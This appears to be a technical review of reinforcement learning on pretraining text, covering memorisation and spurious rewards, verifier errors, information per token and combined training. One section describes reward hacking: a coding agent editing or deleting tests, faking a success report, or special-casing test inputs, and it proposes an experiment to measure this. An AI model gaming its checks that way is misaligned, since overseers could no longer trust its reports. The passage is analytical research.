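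If the 250 million tokens used for RLP were a random sample of the 20 trillion in the full pretraining run, the checkpoint had already been trained on about 99% of them. If they came from the 200 billion tokens that remained in the run, it had been trained on few or none of them. The much earlier checkpoint, trained on 4 trillion tokens, would have been trained on only about 20% of a random sample, but RLP raised its mathematics average from 21.9% to 50.1%. Large gains therefore may not require text that the model has already been trained on, though better answer formatting probably explains much of this gain.

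PretrainZero uses Wikipedia, which its models were almost certainly already trained on. Its reward for choosing a mask peaks when the model recovers the masked words in about a quarter of its attempts, which could easily happen with a name or date the model has only partly memorized.

### Random rewards and remembered answers

Memorisation in Qwen models became a subject of dispute after *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with several kinds of reward, some deliberately useless. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows the gains after 300 steps.

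| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo models, useless rewards mostly brought no improvement or made scores worse.

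Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Its responses were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. During training, the share with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. This shift can't account for the whole gain, because the model trained with random rewards reached 70.8%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, the score would be 57.6% with code in 90% of responses and 60.9% with code in all of them.

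Wu and colleagues found that prompt formatting is a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its official chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, and 72.2% without it. So random rewards brought the model to about the score it could already reach with a plainer prompt. Correct rewards raised its score to 78.5%.

They attribute the rest mainly to remembered answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained on 700 of them at a time. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding the opposite of a good answer quickly ruined performance.

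Random rewards might strengthen what a model has memorized through clipping, which limits how far one batch of responses can move a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. Random rewards push each token's probability up about as often as down, and clipping blocks further pushes in a direction once the probability has moved 20% that way. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.6 and 0.4, so the effects roughly balance. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can block only downward pushes and the token's probability drifts upwards.

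In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues also attribute the gains to clipping, but they think clipping amplifies habits such as reasoning in code, while Wu and colleagues think it amplifies memorised answers.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated how the model retrieves memorized answers. As Qwen2.5-Math trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one and traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could strengthen or suppress this retrieval by scaling particular neurons in those layers.

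These interventions show that specific parts of the network influence the answers, which is better evidence than benchmark scores alone. But Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have improved on some of those questions for other reasons, such as better formatting.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that memory is not the whole explanation, using newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When trained on responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the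 earlier one never finished above 9.5%.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The score of a later OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no questions to remember, so random rewards can evidently also bring out a general skill.

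However, the best runs overstate the gains. In the first experiment, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, even if the reward doesn't use them.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, calls the question open. It weighs clipping and contamination against a third explanation, that bad rewards harm strong models less. It also warns that benchmarks older than a model can make any reward look useful.

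### Whether this carries over to text prediction

The evidence of recitation applies directly to RPT, because completing a truncated problem is also text prediction. It is harder than RPT's task, since the model has to reproduce the last 40% of a problem without an error. A model that can do this will have little trouble predicting a single token.

The incentive to recall is stronger in text prediction with an exact-match reward than under random rewards, because the model is rewarded whenever it remembers the continuation accurately. Random rewards are given no more often for a remembered continuation than for any other response.

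Clipping matters much less because Dong and colleagues made only one update per batch. Clipping compares the current policy with the version that generated the responses. With one update per batch, the two are the same when the update is computed, so clipping should never take effect. Li and colleagues also trained on the current policy's own responses, and RLP's published algorithm makes one update per batch. If random rewards worked only through clipping, they should not help in these designs.

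The cause of the random-reward gains is disputed, so it would be worth training a version of RPT with random rewards, on the same documents and with the same number of responses. Comparing it with ordinary RPT would show how much of the gain depends on predicting the text correctly. Dong and colleagues didn't run this control, and the RLPT preprint doesn't include one either.

The RLPT preprint also reports gains for a model from another family. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 3.4 points higher on SuperGPQA than its supervised starting point. A larger Llama model recited almost none of the problems that Wu and colleagues tested, so these gains are less likely to depend on memorised benchmarks. The gains don't show whether Llama-3.2-3B had already seen the RLPT training texts.

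### New documents, paired comparisons and forecasts

The most direct remedy is to train on documents written after the model's pretraining data ends. The zero recitation rates on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench suggest that this works for whole passages. But new documents often quote old ones, so developers would also need to remove copied passages. They would also need to know the data cutoff for every stage of the model's training. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs after pretraining, and those outputs could contain material that the base model had never seen.

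There is far less new text than old text, so training only on new text gives up the abundance of data that is one of the main attractions of these methods. Keeping old documents and dropping only those that the model can recite would preserve more data. This filter requires a comparison model, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the problems exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed 10%, although neither completed any from the first 60%. The filter would also miss passages that the model remembers only loosely.

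Developers can find out whether memory matters by comparing gains on seen and unseen material, without having to train only on unseen text. The AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 allow a small comparison of this kind, because Qwen models recite some of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems when given 60% of the text.

| Training | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
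|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | +10.2 | between −0.4 and +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards for wrong answers | +10.2 | between −0.4 and +4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLPT | +6.6 | +5.3 |

The ranges cover every reward that Shao and colleagues tested except the one for correct answers. The gains from these rewards shrink on the newer problems, while most of RLPT's gain remains. This is encouraging for RLPT, though each competition has only 30 problems and the models differ. The comparison also tests memory of the benchmark, so it can't show whether the policy recalled its training documents.

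To separate recall from reasoning, researchers would need to measure next-token accuracy before and after RL training, on matched documents from either side of the pretraining cutoff. Suppose accuracy rises from 42% to 45% on the older documents and from 38% to 38.5% on the newer ones. The 2.5-point difference between the gains would suggest that recall accounts for most of the improvement. Detecting a three-point difference between gains at two standard errors takes about 4,400 independent predictions in each of the four groups, far fewer than the two million responses in RPT's training. The real number would be higher because tokens from the same document aren't independent.

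New documents may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory. A model with open training data, such as OLMo, would allow a better-controlled experiment. Researchers could look up which documents were in its training data and compare them with documents from the same period that were not.

Another remedy is to have the model forecast real events. It reads what people knew on a certain date, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability, for example that a parliament will pass a bill by the end of June. The reward depends on the outcome, so an author's choice of words doesn't affect it. If the event happened after the model's training data ended, the model can't have memorised the result.

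A log-probability reward penalises overconfidence on average here too, but not on every question. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one thought leads to a forecast of 0.7 and another to 0.95. The overconfident forecast scores 0.31 nats higher when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and 1.79 nats lower when it doesn't. Since all the responses to a question share one outcome, training will often reinforce the worse forecast and needs many questions to correct this.

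Forecasting tasks can also leak the target. If developers choose the background reading after the event, a later article or an updated web page may reveal the result. They need copies of the sources from before the forecast date and questions that don't give away the outcome through hindsight.

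## Compared with rewards from answer checkers and tests

The main drawback of taking rewards from text is that the next sentence of a document depends on its author, while the answer to a mathematics problem and the outcome of a forecast don't depend on what anyone writes. The groups behind these methods accept this drawback in exchange for more training data. Dong and colleagues credit both RPT and verifier-based rewards with reducing reward hacking, and don't argue that RPT is harder to game. Their only objection to verifiers is that checkable questions are scarce.

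### Correct answers and faithful continuations

A text-prediction reward depends on what one author wrote next, including any mistakes. If a forum user writes "7 × 8 = 54, so the total is 54 + 6 = 60", the reward favors predicting that text, even though the correct total is 62.

| Text stops after | Prediction | Exact-match reward | Is the prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 8 =" | 56 | 0 | Yes |
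| "7 × 8 =" | 54 | 1 | No |
| "the total is 54 + 6 =" | 60 | 1 | Only as a sum; it inherits the earlier mistake |
| "the total is 54 + 6 =" | 62 | 0 | Yes, as the answer to the problem |

A verifier with the right answer on file would reward only a final answer of 62.

The damage from such a mistake depends on whether the model can predict it. Hardly any response will guess 54, so all eight responses usually fail and the model learns nothing from that position. A mistake that many writers make is worse, because the model can learn to expect it and earn rewards for repeating it. A wrong answer key also rewards wrong answers, but a developer can audit several thousand answers, which is impossible for a trillion tokens of web text.

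Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the objection more generally in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, calling the next-token reward a pseudo-reward. They argue that a text can continue in many valid ways, so scoring a prediction against a single fixed continuation makes the objective simplistic and "lacking in rigorous logical verification". They make this argument in an appendix and did not run any text-prediction method to test it. They also have a rival method, PreRL, which trains on mathematics questions with a verifier.

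The criticism fits RPT best. It fits RLPT less well, because RLPT's judge accepts other wordings, and RLP least, because RLP's reward is highest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual distribution of continuations. The criticism also makes verifiers seem better than they are. The verifier that Tan and colleagues use checks only whether the final answer is right, not the logic that led to it. They concede that text prediction can be an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning, which is how most of its proponents use it.

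### When noise averages out

An obvious reply to this criticism is that one author's choice of words is noise, and that noise averages out over a large corpus. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose a scoring rule rejects a share $\varphi$ of good responses and accepts a share $\psi$ of bad ones. If a share $a$ of the policy's responses are good, its expected reward is

$$a(1-\varphi)+(1-a)\psi=\psi+(1-\varphi-\psi)\,a$$

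The errors shrink the incentive to give good responses, but the policy still earns more reward by giving them more often as long as $\varphi+\psi$ is below 1.

| Hypothetical scoring rule | Good responses rejected | Bad responses accepted | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answer checker | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Checker that misreads a fifth of right answers | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Four-option question, where bad responses guess | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
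| Exact match, where the author chose among four equally good words | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the incentive is weak, training needs more data, and that data has to come from more passages. Sampling more responses to the same passage doesn't help, because they all share one target, which reflects one author's taste. Suppose a better thought leads to the word that 55% of writers would use, and a worse thought to the word that the other 45% would use. The update then reinforces the worse thought in 45% of passages, and the better thought's lead reaches two standard errors only after about 400 comparable passages.

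Hatamizadeh and colleagues proved a result of this kind for RLP, showing that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy. This equality holds on average over real continuations but isn't guaranteed for any single document. In the forum example, suppose a confident thought gives 56 a probability of 0.99 and 54 a probability of 0.001, while a vague thought gives them 0.80 and 0.01. In the document with the slip, the vague thought earns 2.3 nats more. If 99 similar documents get the product right, the confident thought earns 0.21 nats more in each of them, or 21 nats in total, which leaves it about 19 nats ahead over all 100 documents.

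This works because slips are rare and scattered. If 60% of documents repeat the same misconception, more text only measures that 60% more precisely.

| Reward | Best policy when 60% of documents repeat an error |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the document | Always give the error |
| Log-probability of the document's words | Give the error a probability of 0.6 |
| Comparison with a correct answer key | Always give the correct answer |

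Next-token prediction, averaged over a corpus, rewards a model for predicting what people usually write. This reward is nearly as good as an answer key in fields where people usually write the truth.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Tsilivis and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on the parity of a list of bits after adding errors to the pretraining data. When they flipped only the final token of some sequences, the model started from a worse point but needed about as much reinforcement learning as before. When they put errors in every token, the errors built up from step to step and did the most damage to the long reasoning chains, the examples a model needs for learning to reason. If each of 50 steps flips the running product 1% of the time, the final answer is right in only 68% of chains, whereas a direct answer with the same error rate is right 99% of the time. But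 the noise was in the pretraining text, so the experiments don't show how well a model learns from a noisy reward.

### How each kind of reward fails

Verifiers fail by rejecting right answers, by accepting wrong ones and, in some programming tasks, by letting the policy tamper with the check itself.

Rejections are often due to formatting, as Lyu found by rescoring the same answers with a more tolerant program. During training, such rejections train the policy to follow the format, which is useful but isn't reasoning. RPT has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it rejects "size" without its leading space.

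Judge models can accept wrong answers, and Zhao and colleagues found that they can accept even answers with no content. Some wrong programs pass unit tests because the tests cover only some inputs.

A coding agent that can edit a project's files may also be able to tamper with its reward by editing the tests, deleting the failing ones or making the test program report success before it has run anything. RPT's policy can't do this because it only outputs text. A policy that answers mathematics questions can't either, so the protection comes from the narrow task, not from the use of documents.

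One advantage of exact-match text prediction is that it limits how much reward a shortcut can earn. Suppose honest attempts at a hard programming task pass the tests 10% of the time, and a patch that recognises the test inputs passes 90% of the time. The shortcut then earns nine times as much reward as honest work. In text prediction, a policy that has neither seen nor memorised the target can't earn more on average than the share of writers who use the most common continuation, and an honest forecaster earns that too. This leaves less to gain from shortcuts, but there is also less to gain from reasoning, judging by RPT's lead of three or four points over direct prediction. The limit doesn't apply to RLPT, because its reward comes from a judge that can accept bad predictions.

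No study that combined the two kinds of reward measured reward hacking under both. The papers on RPT, RMT, RLPT and RLP report benchmark scores before and after verifier training, which don't show whether a model has learned to exploit its checker. The view that text prediction is safer is therefore based on arguments about how the rewards are calculated.

A simple experiment could test whether training on text prediction affects later reward hacking. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one on text prediction, and then train both against deliberately weak unit tests. They could then compare how many of each copy's programs pass those tests but fail a stricter, hidden set.

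### Breadth of material

The strongest argument for text prediction is that ordinary text is more plentiful and covers more subjects. In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that existing reinforcement-learning datasets contain under 10 billion tokens, compared with more than a trillion for pretraining. DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, has 40,000 questions, and OpenR1-Math has 220,000. Nvidia's Nemotron collection has 3.9 million examples, but they are mainly in mathematics, programming and science. Ordinary text also covers law, history, medicine and cooking, where few questions have an answer that a program can check.

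Experiments have made limited use of this breadth. The RPT and RMT experiments used competition mathematics, which verifiers already handle well. In the RLPT preprint, Li and colleagues added curated mathematical questions and answers to their web text. Only RLP and PretrainZero have shown gains from general text alone.

Verifiers can reward solutions that nobody has written down. A test suite can reward a program that is faster than any existing one, and a proof checker can reward a new proof. By contrast, an exact-match reward on held-out text gives a model nothing for finding a shorter argument than the author's. Toby Ord makes a related point about training in general in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He writes that models trained on human writing improve more easily towards the human range of ability than beyond it, while reinforcement learning can take a system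 well past that range on a narrow task but tends not to generalise.

### Information per unit of computation

Ord's essay also explains why reinforcement learning takes so much computation. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. This falls to about 11 bits if the model accounts for how common each token is, and to only about 3 if it is well trained and has processed the preceding text. In pretraining, the model gets those 3 bits for the computation used to process a single token.

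A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. For a 10,000-token response, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For a software task that takes a million tokens, it is at most a millionth of a bit per token. The essay's estimate of a 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold loss comes from this calculation.

Rewarding every predicted token narrows the gap somewhat, because predicting a token takes less thought than solving a hard problem. But the policy writes a group of thoughts for each target, and the target is the only new information the document contributes. RLP's reward gives each thought a precise score, but anyone who knew the model and the target could calculate all of those scores. The policy can therefore learn at most about 3 bits from the text per group, however precise the scores are.

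The table applies Ord's figures to the designs. It uses the average response lengths that Tian and colleagues measured for RMT and RPT, and the maximum length for RLP.

| Training | Information available | Tokens generated for it | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, late stage | 3 bits | 1 | 3 |
| RMT | 3 bits | 8 × 188 = 1,504 | 0.002 |
| RPT | 3 bits | 8 × 872 = 6,976 | 0.0004 |
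| RLP | 3 bits | 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 | 0.00009 |
| Verifier, 10,000-token response | 1 bit | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Verifier, million-token task | 1 bit | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

These figures are rough because RPT and RMT select uncertain tokens, which may carry more than 3 bits, and RLP's thoughts are often shorter than the maximum. Still, the best of these designs provides perhaps 20 times as much information per token as a verifier scoring 10,000-token responses, but less than a thousandth as much as pretraining. Rewarding every position in a document wouldn't change these ratios, since each extra target would need its own group of thoughts.

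Ord warns that these are upper limits and that a model may fall well short of them. The value of the information also matters. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. This counts against text prediction, because much of the information in a target token is about wording.

RLP's best-controlled experiment shows that the number of bits can explain little, because RLP beat a control that had nearly 60,000 times as many targets to learn from. RLP's own targets amounted to about as many words as a novel, which is too few to teach a model much about the world. RLP more likely taught the model to use what it already knew.

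### Training with both rewards

All four groups also tried text prediction as preparation for verifier training. The table compares models after verifier training, with and without the text-prediction stage.

| Method and model | Score without text prediction (%) | Score with it (%) | Difference | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 52.7 | 58.3 | +5.6 | 200 questions |
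| RPT, rerun by Tian and colleagues | 51.00 | 48.50 | −2.5 | 600 questions |
| RMT, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.00 | 54.67 | +3.7 | the same 600 questions |
| RMT, Qwen3-14B | 54.17 | 64.33 | +10.2 | the same 600 questions |
| RLPT, Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 29.9 | +2.3 | AIME24: 30 problems, 64 attempts each |
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.90 | 42.51 | +2.6 | eight benchmarks |
| RLP, Nemotron 12B | 65.31 | 68.09 | +2.8 | seven benchmarks |

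Six of the seven differences are positive, but most are small, and the two results for RPT disagree.

Dong and colleagues used 256 questions for verifier training and 200 for testing, all from Skywork-OR1, a collection of questions with checkable answers. The RPT model rose from 56.3% to 58.3%, and the original model rose from 51.2% to 52.7%. Verifier training therefore added about the same amount to both, and nearly all of RPT's final lead existed before it. Dong and colleagues conclude that RPT gives a higher upper bound, but about 60 updates on 256 questions can't establish an upper bound. The lead is also uncertain. With 200 questions, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about five points, though testing both models on the same questions probably reduces it.

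RPT was trained on competition problems and their solutions. Dong and colleagues do not report checking whether any of those problems also appear among the Skywork questions. Any overlap would give RPT an unfair advantage.

The control, a copy of the model that continued ordinary next-token training on the same texts, scored 10.7% before verifier training and 13.0% after it. Training a reasoning model on plain documents evidently largely stopped it from reasoning. This makes the control a weak comparison, because any method that avoided the problem would have looked good beside it.

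In the rerun, Tian and colleagues used far more verifier training, with 4,096 Skywork questions, and RPT's advantage disappeared. Its deficit of 2.5 points is less than one standard error, so it doesn't show that RPT does harm. One possible explanation for the different results is that RPT gives an early advantage that disappears with enough verifier training. The limit on response length may also explain the difference, because a tight limit penalises models that think at length. The limit was 4,096 tokens in the rerun and 32,000 in the original test.

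The same limit makes RMT's result harder to interpret. Its lead of 10.2 points with Qwen3-14B is more than three standard errors, the only difference in the table clearly too large for chance on its own test. But RMT had taught that model to write thoughts of under 200 tokens. The untrained Qwen3-14B scored 12.84% before verifier training, which suggests that it often ran out of space before answering. RMT's lead may come partly from shorter thoughts and partly from its ordinary next-token loss.

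Li and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they also report RLPT without any verifier training.

| Score on first attempt, Qwen3-4B (%) | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Minerva | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage | 83.6 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 46.0 |
| Then RLPT | 87.4 | 77.1 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 51.8 |
| Then verifier training only | 89.1 | 76.3 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 52.5 |
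| Then RLPT and verifier training | 90.6 | 79.7 | 42.1 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 54.3 |

RLPT adds 5.8 points to the average by itself, and verifier training adds 6.4. Using both adds 8.2 points, less than the roughly 12 that might be expected if the model learned different things from each. Most of what it learns from the two stages seems to overlap, and the curated mathematics in RLPT's data may account for some of this.

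The combined model scores higher on all five benchmarks. That consistency is more convincing than its 2.3-point gain on AIME24, which is less than one problem out of thirty. It also solves more AIME24 problems within eight attempts (53.5% compared with 49.8%). But it received more training in total, and Li and colleagues report no control that used the same computation for a longer run with the verifier. The average gain of 1.8 points could therefore come from the extra training.

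RLP's lead shrinks in percentage points after further training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that its gains compound. With Qwen3-1.7B, the lead over continued pretraining fell from 5.2 points to 2.6, and with Nemotron, the lead over the base model fell from 18.5 to 2.8. Later training teaches every model the format, so the lead would be expected to shrink if much of it came from formatting. The remaining two or three points are a better estimate of what RLP itself contributes.

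That later training consisted mostly of supervised learning on about 456,000 worked examples. The verifier stage was a single pass over 7,500 mathematics problems with a batch size of 1,024, which is about seven updates if the batch size counts problems. RLP's lead therefore remained after a lot of supervised training but very little verifier training.

With Qwen3-1.7B, RLP's lead is consistent across benchmarks, from 1.2 points on AIME25 to 4.1 on GPQA. With Nemotron, the results are less consistent, with RLP 12.8 points ahead on AMC23, which has about 40 problems, but 6.3 points behind on MMLU-Pro when the model samples its answers instead of giving its most likely one. For Qwen3-1.7B, the control saw as much text as RLP but used far less computation, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues report no scores after further training for the 6-billion-token control.

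Changes to verifier training alone can produce gains of this size. In PreRL, the model answers a question, a verifier marks the answer, and the update adjusts the probability of the response as though there had been no question. Training collapsed after about 150 steps when these updates used both right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues therefore applied them only to wrong answers, for a short initial phase (10 to 25 steps worked best), and then switched to ordinary verifier training. Qwen3-4B averaged 57.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.8% without the first phase. Changing only the reinforcement-learning algorithm produced averages from 49.6% to 57.0%. A two-point gain from text prediction is modest if it takes thousands of GPU-hours.

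### Turning documents into checkable questions

In work presented at ICLR 2026, Cen and colleagues at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University tried to combine the breadth of documents with definite answers that a verifier can check. Their model answers questions that another model has written about a text, instead of predicting the text itself.

Their pipeline first discards documents that are uninformative or make no sense on their own. A language model assigns each remaining document a subject and up to three kinds of reader, such as a patient or a health journalist. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then writes a question from each reader's point of view, with a short answer taken from the document. A smaller model checks that the document supports the answer and that the question doesn't reveal it. About a million documents yielded 1.2 million questions. Many of these cover subjects that other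 collections mostly lack, such as commerce and everyday life.

This removes much of the noise in text prediction, because a date or a name has few valid alternatives, whereas the next word of a sentence may have dozens. But a few short questions capture little of a document's reasoning. In one published example, based on a Wikipedia article about a Canadian bank, the question is whether the bank belongs to the national deposit insurance scheme. The model answers without seeing the article, so it has to recall the fact or guess, and a guess is right half the time.

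Cen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 150,000 of the questions, after a short supervised stage. The model averaged 52.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a control that continued pretraining on a million source documents before the same supervised stage. The best of three controls with cleaned-up documents averaged 48.7%. More than half of the lead over that control comes from MATH-500, where the model scored 58.0% and the control scored 44.4%. Qwen2.5 models of other sizes can recite many MATH-500 problems, so that gain deserves some caution. The paper doesn't report a score for the supervised stage alone, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unclear.

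Cen and colleagues also report matching continued pretraining with up to 100 times fewer tokens, counting the tokens in the source documents but not those the model generates. On MMLU-Pro, about 10 million tokens of documents did as well as a billion tokens of pretraining. If the full run of 150,000 questions corresponds to the 100 million tokens at the top of their comparison, 10 million tokens correspond to about 15,000 questions. With 16 responses to each question and up to 2,560 tokens per response, the model may have generated as many as 614 million tokens, so the method may save little computation.

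The method also lacks the simple comparison that makes RPT's reward hard to influence. Instead, a language model judges whether each answer matches the reference. Cen and colleagues describe the cost of running this judge as an obstacle to larger experiments, and they do not report testing it against empty or manipulative answers. The reward still measures fidelity to the source rather than truth, because the quality check compares each answer with the source document. If a web page repeats a popular misconception, that misconception becomes the reference answer.
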